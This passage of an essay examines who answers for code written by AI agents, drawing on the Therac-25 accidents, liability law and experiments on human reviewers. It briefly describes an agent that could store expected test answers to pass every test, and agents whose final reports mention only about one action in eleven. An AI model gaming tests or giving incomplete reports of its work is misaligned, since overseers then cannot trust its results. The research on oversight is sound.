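The best-documented accidents happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. Leveson's *Medical Devices* describes how an operator in March 1986 typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. Because of a timing error in the software, a quick correction could leave the machine in a dangerous state. When she started the beam, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's documentation did not explain. The screen showed a dose of 6 units out of 202, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient should have received 180 rads but probably received between 16,500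 and 25,000, and he died five months later.

Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. One reportedly said the machine could not overdose anyone, and the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled AECL staff telling him they knew of no other such accidents. But AECL must have known of at least one, in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April, and it overdosed another patient on 11 April. The software error was found only after that overdose, and largely because of Hager's persistence.

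All four barriers appear in this history, though not always in the expected form. Many hands were involved with the machine, but one person wrote its software. He wrote it over several years, starting from routines for an older model, and left AECL in 1986. None of the AECL employees questioned by an injured patient's lawyers could say anything about his education or experience. The lawyers tried to question him too, but the parties settled first. Having an identifiable programmer, who presumably had some understanding of the code, gave the patients neither an explanation nor anyone to answer to them.

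Blaming the accidents on bugs hid decisions that people had made. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of "Computer selects wrong mode" at four in a billion, without giving a reason. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error as the machine in Tyler, but its hardware locks prevented any injury. Someone decided to remove those locks from the later model, and Leveson and Turner therefore object to accounts that blame only a software error.

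Blaming the computer fits least well, because AECL refused to suspect it. After the Hamilton accident, the company blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not make the switch fail. But too much faith in a computer can have the same effect, since in both cases nobody examines what people did. As for ownership without liability, AECL claimed proprietary rights in the software's design, and the first patient's lawsuit did not prompt it to investigate.

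By Nissenbaum's account, accountability was already weak when people wrote every line of software. That is hard to reconcile with a version of premise 1 in which people used to answer for software and agents have ended that. Critics can still use her argument if they change it to say that weak accountability made software worse than it needed to be, and that removing the remaining people will make it worse still. The second claim is a prediction about agents, which a comparison with the past cannot establish.

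The Therac-25 also shows why a low failure rate may not be enough. Leveson points out that the software was highly reliable and had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. AECL took this record as evidence that the software was safe.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, finds that machine learning has made all four barriers harder to overcome. A company that builds on someone else's trained model adds everyone who made the model to the many hands. Errors also become easier to excuse. Suppose engineers promise that a program will classify 94% of skin tumours correctly, and it does. They can then dismiss each misclassified tumour as part of the expected 6%, even though people decided that 94% was good enough. A team that releases code that nobody has read, after it passes enough hidden tests, could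 make the same excuse to a family that paid for two tickets and got one.

Cooper and colleagues add a new scapegoat, the human user, whom manufacturers accuse of misusing the product, and mention accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. But they don't regard the barriers as permanent. Researchers treated discrimination by algorithms as a fault that developers had to correct, rather than accepting it as one more unavoidable bug. The same could happen with agent-written code if customers and regulators refused to accept "the agent did it" as a final explanation.

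### Blame without control

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are usually responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it, could have known what might happen, and acted freely. The less people can control or predict what a machine does, the less reasonable it is to blame them. The machine cannot take the blame either, so no one is held responsible.

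Agents that write code seem to fit this description. No engineer at the payments company wrote or expected the rule that ignores purchase identifiers. But the engineers chose not to read the code, and chosen ignorance is not usually an excuse. They also knew that unread code would contain some errors, even if they could not have named this one. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and lost control of it. He may not have been able to foresee how fast it would spread. Nobody would accept that excuse today, and people will probably also stop accepting surprise at what agents do as an excuse.

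The gap in responsibility remains for errors that no reasonable reading or testing would have caught, but programs written by people have those too. For other errors, someone can answer for the decision to release the code, the choice of tests, and any steps taken to limit the damage.

It is less clear whether that person can answer for the code itself. Bovens' definition of accountability includes explaining one's conduct, but a person can be fined for a program they cannot explain. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) reports on students whose agents wrote both the specification and the code for their projects. The median student read 30% of the code before committing it. Seventeen students, or 52%, felt responsible for its defects, but six of them could not have changed the code without the agent. One student wrote, "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer". The comparison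 works only for students who could explain their program's structure, because an engineer who has never laid a brick can still calculate whether a wall will stand. The students were working to a deadline, and professionals with more at stake may behave differently.

Nobody can inspect everything agents produce, so Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) propose in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* that developers inspect selected evidence, such as the reasons for important decisions, the assumptions and the known limits. The proposal is untested, and much depends on who selects the evidence. If the agent does, the developer may see only what supports the agent's work, which is why Dykstra wants records that people can examine without relying on the agent's summary.

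A person can reasonably answer for code they haven't read if they can explain what the software was supposed to do and why the evidence that it worked seemed sufficient, and if they or a colleague can find the cause when it fails. If a company appoints someone who doesn't meet these conditions, it has only decided who will be blamed for a failure.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) summarises her idea as the nearest human operator taking the blame for a failure despite having had little real control. The operator in Tyler could stop a treatment, so on paper she supervised the machine. But the screen reported an underdose, the video link to the patient was unplugged, and the audio link was broken. An inquiry that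 looked only at who pressed the key could have left her with the blame. An operator involved in one of the accidents, whom Leveson does not identify, testified that she had learned in training that an overdose was virtually impossible. Leveson concludes that companies cannot leave checking to operators without giving them some way to detect errors.

An engineer who has to approve 200 agent-written changes a day is in a similar position, especially if supervisors often miss errors even when they have time. Critics who demand a human signature on every change need to say what else the signer gets, such as time, access to the evidence and the authority to refuse, because without those the signature protects the company more than its customers.

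An article on AIhub argues that such people also correct many of the machine's errors before anyone is harmed, and that the machine gets the credit for the resulting reliability. If that is true of code review, a company may conclude from its low failure rate that the reviewers are unnecessary, and learn only after they have gone that they were keeping the rate low.

### The case against full autonomy

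In a 2025 paper, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They rank systems by how much control people give up, from a model whose output does not affect what the program does next, to an agent that writes and runs new code by itself. After considering values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, they argue that the risks to people grow as control passes to the system, and they recommend agents that leave people meaningful control. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers indicated a massive Soviet missile attack. People compared several warning systems and realised that no missiles were coming.

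The example of the *Vincennes* supports the case for independent evidence at least as strongly as the case for human control. In 1988 the American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew was in charge but deferred to the sophisticated computer system tracking the aircraft. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two other warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not challenge the *Vincennes* because they believed its computer gave it better information.

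Mitchell and colleagues could also be right that each step towards autonomy adds risks, but that would not settle whether software fails more often overall. Taking people out removes both their mistakes and their corrections, and finding out which matters more requires measurement. Risk also depends on whether a person reviews an agent's work before it takes effect, not only on how freely the agent works. At Stripe, a person still approves the merge, so an agent's bad change does not reach a customer's card without that approval. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is strongest where an agent's action takes effect immediately and nobody can undo it.

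### What courts and contracts ask for

Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming handbook *Clean Code*, announced in July 2026 that he had stopped reading his agents' code. Seemann, writing afterwards about releasing AI-generated software, first asked how one could then know whether the code was correct. His second reaction was that he had never known for certain by reading it. Careful reviews catch many defects but not all, and programmers who write tests first still forget some cases. He sees no inherent barrier to developing software entirely with language models, as long as the result is better than what people produce.

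Seemann's doubts concern what happens after a serious failure, when a judge like the one he imagines looks for a person to sentence. He cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which individual developers could end up taking the blame. That is weak evidence about ordinary errors, because Volkswagen's software was deliberately designed to cheat on emissions tests. His other example is closer to an ordinary error. When Denmark's traffic authority approved Tesla's driver-assistance system in June 2026, it made drivers ultimately responsible and required them to keep paying attention. Seemann expects people to gamble that nothing will go wrong. Engineers who sign off code they haven't read would be making a similar bet, with the same risk of being blamed if the system fails.

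The Stanford Law School article appeared in February 2026, soon after StrongDM announced that people would neither write nor review its code. It identifies gaps in liability and disclosure. If an access-control system fails because of an error nobody saw, the article raises the question of whether the engineers who designed the process, the provider of the AI model or the company that sold the product should be liable. A vendor can truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software, other agents tested it and the scores passed a threshold, but no industry standard defines a sufficient score. No purchasing checklist covers whether the agents that write and test the code have the same blind spots.

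The third gap is that contracts still carry "as is" disclaimers. The article suggests that a confident vendor could instead offer a warranty tied to its test results. No vendor had done so, partly because insurers had no category for software that no person had reviewed, and because investors might see such a warranty as voluntarily accepting liability.

The gap in liability looks narrower in Europe. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, whether or not anyone was careless. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect when one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to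 prove. An "as is" clause in the contract does not remove the manufacturer's liability. Code that nobody can explain could therefore hurt the manufacturer in court.

The directive compensates private individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, such as a double charge on a credit card. It also excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

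The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a human supervisor. As Farrag and Saber explain, Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring, credit and similar uses, and to August 2028 for regulated products.

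These dates don't determine whether someone must read agent-written code. Farrag and Saber note that the Act does not classify coding agents as high-risk. The duty also applies to a system in use, so a company that sells a hiring program must make it possible for people to oversee the program's decisions, but Article 14 does not require the company to have a person read the code.

Vendors of coding agents assign responsibility by contract. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The documents usually gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for checking it. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review "as appropriate". Anthropic's consumer terms cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer paid.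 Replit and JetBrains also require users to compensate them for certain claims. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims over output, but not if they switched off or ignored relevant safety features.

Treude observes that these documents treat delegating work to an agent as another way of using a tool, so the user stays responsible however much the agent did alone. This made sense when the tool suggested the next line and a programmer accepted or rejected it. But a company that lets agents write and release software overnight has agreed to check their work, while setting up a process in which nobody looks at it.

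Farrag and Saber asked whether anyone could later establish that the checking took place. They compared vendors' terms with the documentation for four coding agents and with the controls on GitHub, a site where many teams store code and review changes. They traced who was responsible at each of nine events, from assigning a task to releasing the result. At the merge, two of the tools required a person to act, one only recommended a check, and one let an agent approve changes below a risk threshold. The terms for Cursor, a coding tool, make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation says the product does the evaluation itself and records the result as an approval.

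Farrag and Saber found no record in the documents they collected that would show a user had carried out the check the terms require. An approval shows that someone with authority pressed a button, but even before agents, it did not prove that the person understood what they were approving. It is difficult, however, to establish from documentation that records are missing. Other readers tested eight of the study's claims that something was absent and refuted five. The finding about records comes from the version revised after that test.

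The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, has a stricter rule. Contributors may use AI tools, but an agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that every patch needs, in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The project's documentation also makes the signer responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code in the patch and for the contribution as a whole. A separate line names the AI tool. The signature can't prove that the signer reviewed the code, but a maintainer can question them and stop accepting their patches if the answers are poor, which makes the maintainer a forum in Bovens' sense.

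### Who pays, who explains and who prevents a repeat

Suppose that on a Friday night the payments company releases a change that no one has read. The change affects monthly season tickets, and by Monday the program has overcharged 4,000 customers by €90 each, or €360,000 in total. Some of them have missed a rent payment and owe their bank a fee.

Whether an engineer read the change makes almost no difference to who bears the losses. The company has to pay back the €360,000 either way. Customers are less certain to recover their bank fees. The new directive does not cover purely financial losses, so they have to rely on their contract or on national law. If the company tries to recover its costs from the agent's vendor, the result depends on their agreement. Under terms like the consumer ones Treude read, it would get back little more than its subscription fee.

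Explaining the failure is harder. The card network wants to know why the program charged people twice and whether it will happen again. The company's records show that one agent wrote the change, another approved it and every test passed, but not why the double charges happened. An engineer who has never seen the code can still investigate. She can run the old and new versions on the same purchases, find the rule that treats a renewal as a failed payment, and show that the double charges stop when she removes it. She needs complete records, readable code and enough skill to judge what the agents tell her about it. Stanford Law School fears that such skills will have declined because people stopped reading code years earlier. A company can lose the ability to explain failures without noticing, since nothing tests it until something goes wrong.

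Preventing similar errors takes more than fixing the one that occurred. A test for season tickets would stop this error and perhaps no other. AECL corrected one fault after another in the Therac-25, and Leveson and Turner conclude that this did not make the machine safe, because accidents rarely happen twice in exactly the same way. A better response would be a separate limit that blocks a second charge of the same amount to a card until the customer confirms it. Like the Therac-20's hardware locks, it would protect against errors that nobody has found, whether or not anyone reads the main program. But someone has to think of it, accept that it will annoy parents buying two identical tickets, and have the authority to impose it.

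Defenders of unread code can reply that the law needs only to make the company pay for failures. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, a company that loses money on every failure has a reason to prevent failures by whatever method works best. It will hire human readers if they are worth their cost, or buy tests if those do better, and no judge has to decide how software should be written. Cooper and colleagues support strict liability for harms that many people contribute to, because it moves the cost of "bad luck" from the victims to those best placed to prevent it.

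The case for keeping someone answerable is moral as well as economic. *Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, argues that a company can wrong people without being careless in the usual sense, by handing work that involves care for others to inanimate instruments that cannot care. On that view, a company that delegates its customers' payments to agents owes those customers something when the agents fail, even if delegating was reasonable.

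This is a good answer to critics who think nobody can be liable for code that no human has read. It also means premise 2 is wrong about one part of answerability, since a company can bear the consequences of code its staff never read. But incentives work only if the company bears the losses. Customers rarely sue over €9, a three-person firm may be unable to pay for a large failure, and insurers who cannot assess unread code cannot charge careful firms less. Payment also cannot undo some harms, such as a fatal dose of radiation.

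Strict liability also does little to produce explanations and may discourage them. Nissenbaum recommended keeping accountability separate from the duty to compensate. Leveson and Turner report that fear of liability makes it hard to learn the details of serious engineering mistakes. Lawyers in a Therac-25 lawsuit looked for the machine's programmer, but the case settled before he gave evidence, so the public learned nothing from him.

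The explanation came because hospital physicists and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had other grounds for demanding one. The physicists compared their experiences at user meetings and pressed AECL to respond. In May 1986 the FDA declared the machine defective and asked for a plan to correct it. The agency kept responding to AECL's answers with more questions, and AECL completed the fifth and final revision of the plan in July 1987. The physicists and the FDA needed someone at AECL who could work out what the code did, but they didn't need proof that a second person had read it before its release.

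## Experiments on people who use or supervise AI

When a regulator demands an explanation, as the FDA did over the Therac-25, it depends on someone inside the company who can still work out what the code does. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a reason to expect automation to make such people scarcer. She argued that designers automate the routine work and leave people the cases the machine cannot handle, which tend to be the hardest. But people learn to deal with hard cases by doing routine work, so operators who mostly watch lose the practice they will need when the machine fails.

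Suppose an engineer used to write ten small changes to her company's payment program each month, but for the past two years she has only approved an agent's changes. The agent fixes simple faults itself, so the company calls her at night only about faults the agent could not fix, in code she no longer knows well.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research that followed. When automation is reliable, people monitor it less, which researchers call complacency. People are also prone to automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in 2010 and found both problems in experts and novices. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention.

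These findings combine effects that need different remedies. An engineer may never learn how a program works because a machine wrote it, she may know the program well but barely look at a change, or she may look closely and still not recognise the fault. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analytical framework, makes a similar division and adds fatigue from repeated approval requests. A course on the payment program might help with the first problem but would do little for a tired reviewer.

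### Less learning

The best-known experiment on learning comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant, built on the model GPT-4o, capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

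The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 17%, but that is about 15 percentage points. The effect is fairly large, at about three quarters of a standard deviation, and a gap of that size would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if AI made no difference. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). However, all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

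The groups differed most on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. That fits Bainbridge's hypothesis, since the assistant removed small failures from which people would have learned to handle larger ones.

People in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 participants into six patterns of use.

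| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the code to the assistant | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
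| Had the assistant debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The people in the first and fourth rows worked in nearly the same way, except that those in the first then asked about the code. But the first row has only two people, and participants chose their own approach. More capable or more curious programmers may ask more questions and would do better on a quiz anyway, so the table can't show that asking questions preserves understanding.

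Learning a library is also different from understanding a particular program, which *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested with 54 computer science students. The students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their code directly, and the other had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The students then answered questions about their own code, mostly from memory. The agent group built more accurate games in less time but scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations (p < 0.002).

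The agent group did worse at recalling what their code contained and at explaining what parts of it were for, but not clearly worse at predicting the effects of a change to it. Naur cared most about this last part of understanding, so the result counts in the agents' favour. However, each student answered only about three prediction questions, and the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

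Balepur and colleagues also gave the students 20 minutes to extend their games without the agent, for example by adding a reset button. The agent group did slightly better, because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. Better code roughly made up for weaker understanding in this experiment, but a company can't count on that when the problem is in the agent's code.

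A third experiment connects understanding code to finding errors in it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short Java method by hand and another with a chat model. The researchers then planted small logical errors in both. Participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves, and they finished 20% faster. Everyone worked both ways, so the difference can't be explained by one group being more skilled than the other. The abstract reports a statistically significant drop in comprehension among people who relied heavily on the chat, but it doesn't state whether the 11% difference was significant.

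An advantage of 11% is modest, and ordinary reviewers never had it, because they read code that someone else wrote. When an agent writes the code, the team loses the author who could answer the reviewer's questions. Oertel and colleagues also describe two smaller studies with less worrying results. In one, with 15 participants, an AI assistant improved performance but not comprehension of the existing code. In the other, with 21 participants, comprehension hardly differed with and without AI. Studies this small could miss a real difference in either direction.

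People may remember more when they expect questions. Oertel and colleagues also describe three experiments, each with 172 participants, in which people who handed mental work to a tool did better immediately but worse on a later surprise memory test. The disadvantage almost disappeared when participants knew about the test in advance, even though they still had to use the tool. If this holds for code, an engineer who knows she will have to explain the payment program to a regulator may learn more about it than one who only has to approve it. But the people in Anthropic's experiment also knew a quiz was coming, and those with AI still learned less. The researchers had told them to work as fast as possible, as many employers do.

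All these experiments measured learning within an hour or two, while Bainbridge was concerned with skills that fade over a career. The evidence about programmers' long-term skills is mostly self-reported. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that when they program with AI, they use a debugger to step through code less often and lose track of what their code is supposed to do more often. They also reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. If they are right, they still get practice at repairing faults, but less at the slow tracing that teaches people how a program works.

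### Less attention and missed faults

To measure which errors supervisors catch, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the automated checks, and in the remaining two it was wrong but passed them. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

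Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. The automated checks had caught none of the 71. Critics of removing people can therefore cite the 28 fixes as the human contribution, while defenders can cite the 43 faults that remained after a person had looked for problems.

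One task resembles the payment program. The agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would immediately see that the balance was not zero, as it should have been.

The researchers traced how far each person got, which helps to separate a lack of attention from a lack of ability.

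| What happened on the 43 tasks where the fault remained | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automated check alone | 6 |
| The participant checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the fault and did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the fault and did not manage to fix it | 4 |

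Only the first row is clearly a failure of attention, and only the last two are clearly failures of ability. The largest group could be either. Someone who asks the agent to "check the code" may not have tried to think of a better test, or may not know how to. This makes it doubtful that telling reviewers to pay more attention would help much.

The participants did not know how poorly they were doing. On 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a fault in place, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A company that asked reviewers to escalate changes they felt unsure about would have caught few of these faults. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar earlier finding that developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

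Seeing a failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this difference suggestive, because it is barely significant (p = 0.046) and the second group had only six people. Feedback seemed to help more. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from guessing that the researchers had set traps.

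The experiment had no group that checked code written by people, so it does not show that agents' faults are harder to find than people's, or that working with an agent made anyone worse at finding faults.

### Explanations, pauses and occasional checks

To give reviewers less to read, a model can write assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result, and a person can check those instead of the whole program. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals, judged whether such assertions matched short Python functions. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but recognised only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident about both kinds of assertion, although the difference in accuracy was significant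 (p < 0.001).

In the most extreme case, a function returned the items two lists had in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion compared this result with a list that kept repeats, so it would have rejected some correct answers. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Most of the assertions came with a plain-English explanation, which was accurate in some cases and flawed in others. Even accurate explanations did not help significantly. People did worse with explanations that left something out than with accurate ones (p = 0.037), and were more confident than with no explanation. The agent's account of its own work might therefore persuade the engineer at the payments company without helping her judge it.

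A forced pause makes reviewers think before they see the machine's answer. For example, an engineer might have to write down how a change to refunds could go wrong before she can open the test results. In a 2021 controlled experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited in the book-length guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 199 participants relied less on wrong AI advice when the system made them think first. The experiment did not involve code, and there seems to be no equivalent for code review. The guide warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past the pause, and that under an impossible deadline, the pause could leave less time for the cases with the worst consequences.

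Many people who work with agents look only at the finished result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of supervision in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that looks things up on the web. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three of those participants noticed.

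The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. In the last study, 12 people judged finished answers with the ordinary record of the agent's steps and with the new screen. They were right 73% of the time with the ordinary record and 77% with the new screen, a difference of two judgements out of 48. These results are consistent with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new screen, though this could also be chance. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new screen, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record.

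These studies provide little evidence about how often someone should check an agent's work. In the last one, everyone reviewed the work after the agent had finished, so there was no comparison with people who watched it throughout. Participants could also do the task themselves in a browser, which an engineer can't do with a thousand changed files. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers who supervised agents, but they had mostly delegated small tasks, for which live monitoring was optional.

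Someone who checks only occasionally also depends on what the agent reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 real programming sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Many of the omissions may not matter, since a supervisor doesn't need to know every file an agent opened. But the reports covered no more in sessions that later needed a person's correction than in those that didn't, so a supervisor could not use a thin report as a warning sign.

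### Rare faults and better models

The experiments used small tasks and, mostly, models that companies have since replaced. Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Oertel and colleagues ran a small model on their own machine with its reasoning mode switched off. The assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Better models would probably not remove the effect on learning. GPT-4o could already write complete solutions to both Trio tasks, so people with a stronger model would have had no more reason to think for themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to increase this loss, because agents require even less from the user than a chat assistant does.

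The results on catching faults are harder to apply to current models. The agent in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment delivered wrong code in four of six tasks, and current models would rarely fail so often on such short functions. Reviewers today therefore have fewer faults to miss, but based on the older research on complacency, they can be expected to look less carefully too. One person the researchers interviewed described checking the system's work at first and then stopping "once I know it is doing a good job".

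An invented example shows how this affects the value of review. Suppose the agent puts a hidden fault into one in every 200 changes to the payment program, and a reviewer spends eight minutes on each change and catches 40% of the faults. Over 1,000 changes, the reviewer spends 133 hours and catches two of the five faults. That may be a poor use of an engineer's time if the faults are duplicate tickets that the company can refund, but a very good one if either of the two caught would have sent a payroll to the wrong accounts. The catch rate might also fall well below 40% when 199 of every 200 changes are fine.

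Professionals may do better than these participants, because they know their own systems and suffer when those systems fail. One participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. But the participants had a complete written list of requirements for a single function. An engineer at the payments company may have to remember that parents buy identical tickets, because nobody wrote it down.

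### Whether supervisors need to understand the code

People who defend using code that no one has read can accept most of these findings but argue that they concern the wrong skill. They can say that a supervisor of agents needs to know what the program must do and how such programs tend to fail, so forgetting how the code works would be no worse than forgetting how the compiler works.

How people found the hidden faults gives this reply some support. Of the 28 faults that participants fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, 26 came from checks aimed at a particular requirement. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program treated uppercase and lowercase letters the same, tested it, and found the fault. That took knowledge of the specification and some idea of where programs go wrong. But programming skill also seemed to help. Beginners fixed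 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Kaufman and Murali's experiment is the closest thing to a direct test, because an assertion is a small piece of a specification. People missed half of the incorrect assertions, and more experienced programmers did no better, which counts against the reply. However, participants only had to decide whether an assertion matched a function and its description, not whether the description was what customers wanted, which is the judgement that defenders most want to leave to people. People who can't read a formal assertion reliably might also still be able to judge a concrete example, such as a charge followed by an equal refund.

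None of these experiments separates knowledge of the specification from knowledge of the code. To do that, researchers could give one group of engineers the requirements, the tests and a record of past failures, and give another group the same time to study the code. They could then break the program and compare how quickly each group finds the cause and how well it predicts what a repair will do. If the first group did as well as the second, premise 2 of the critics' argument would be much weaker.

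## Whether machine checks can replace a human reader

Premise 3 of the critics' argument is that nothing else supplies what human readers gave. On reliability, human readers are not hard to match, since the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the hidden faults. But the automated checks had missed those faults too, so a team that replaces readers with tests needs better tests than the ones in the experiment. It can also have a second AI model read the code, or require a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

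### What a run of passing tests supports

Suppose the payment program handles 3,000 test purchases without a mistake. If it fails on a share p of all purchases, and the purchases are independent of one another, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If a team rules out any p that gives such a run less than a 5% chance, the largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, that of 1 − p is about −p, so the solution is close to 3/n. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, calls this the rule of three. For 3,000 passes, it gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate.

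The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but showing that takes a lot of testing. To support a rate below 10 errors in a million, the program would have to handle 300,000 purchases in a row without an error. For a rate below one in a billion, it would have to handle three billion. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever an agent changes the program.

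The rule assumes that the test purchases are a random sample of real purchases. Suppose 0.5% of real orders contain two identical tickets, and the program gets every one of them wrong. If an agent invents 3,000 test orders with one ticket each, the program will pass them all, yet fail on real orders five times as often as the rule's limit. A random sample of 3,000 real orders would include about 15 with identical tickets and would almost certainly reveal the fault. Engineers usually write tests to exercise particular features, so the rule does not apply to them. Stripe's three million tests would support a failure rate below one in a million only if each were a randomly chosen payment.

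Tests also become unreliable when the agent can see them. In the extreme case, the agent could write a program that stores the 3,000 expected answers and looks them up. It would pass every time, however badly it handled other inputs. StrongDM relies on holdout scenarios, which prevent this by staying hidden from the agents. But they become less effective with reuse, because each time a team tells its agents which scenario failed and reruns the same set, the agents learn a little more about what is in it.

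*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an idea of how much ordinary tests miss. Agents often compete on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems whose tests people had screened for fairness. When other researchers later wrote stronger tests for these problems, about 19% of the agents' solutions that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. Some of the new tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, so the share of solutions that were actually wrong is probably lower.

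Even a hidden, representative test needs a correct expected answer. If a model misreads the refund rules and then writes both the code and the tests, the code will pass all 3,000 tests, which shows only that the model applied the same misreading to both.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

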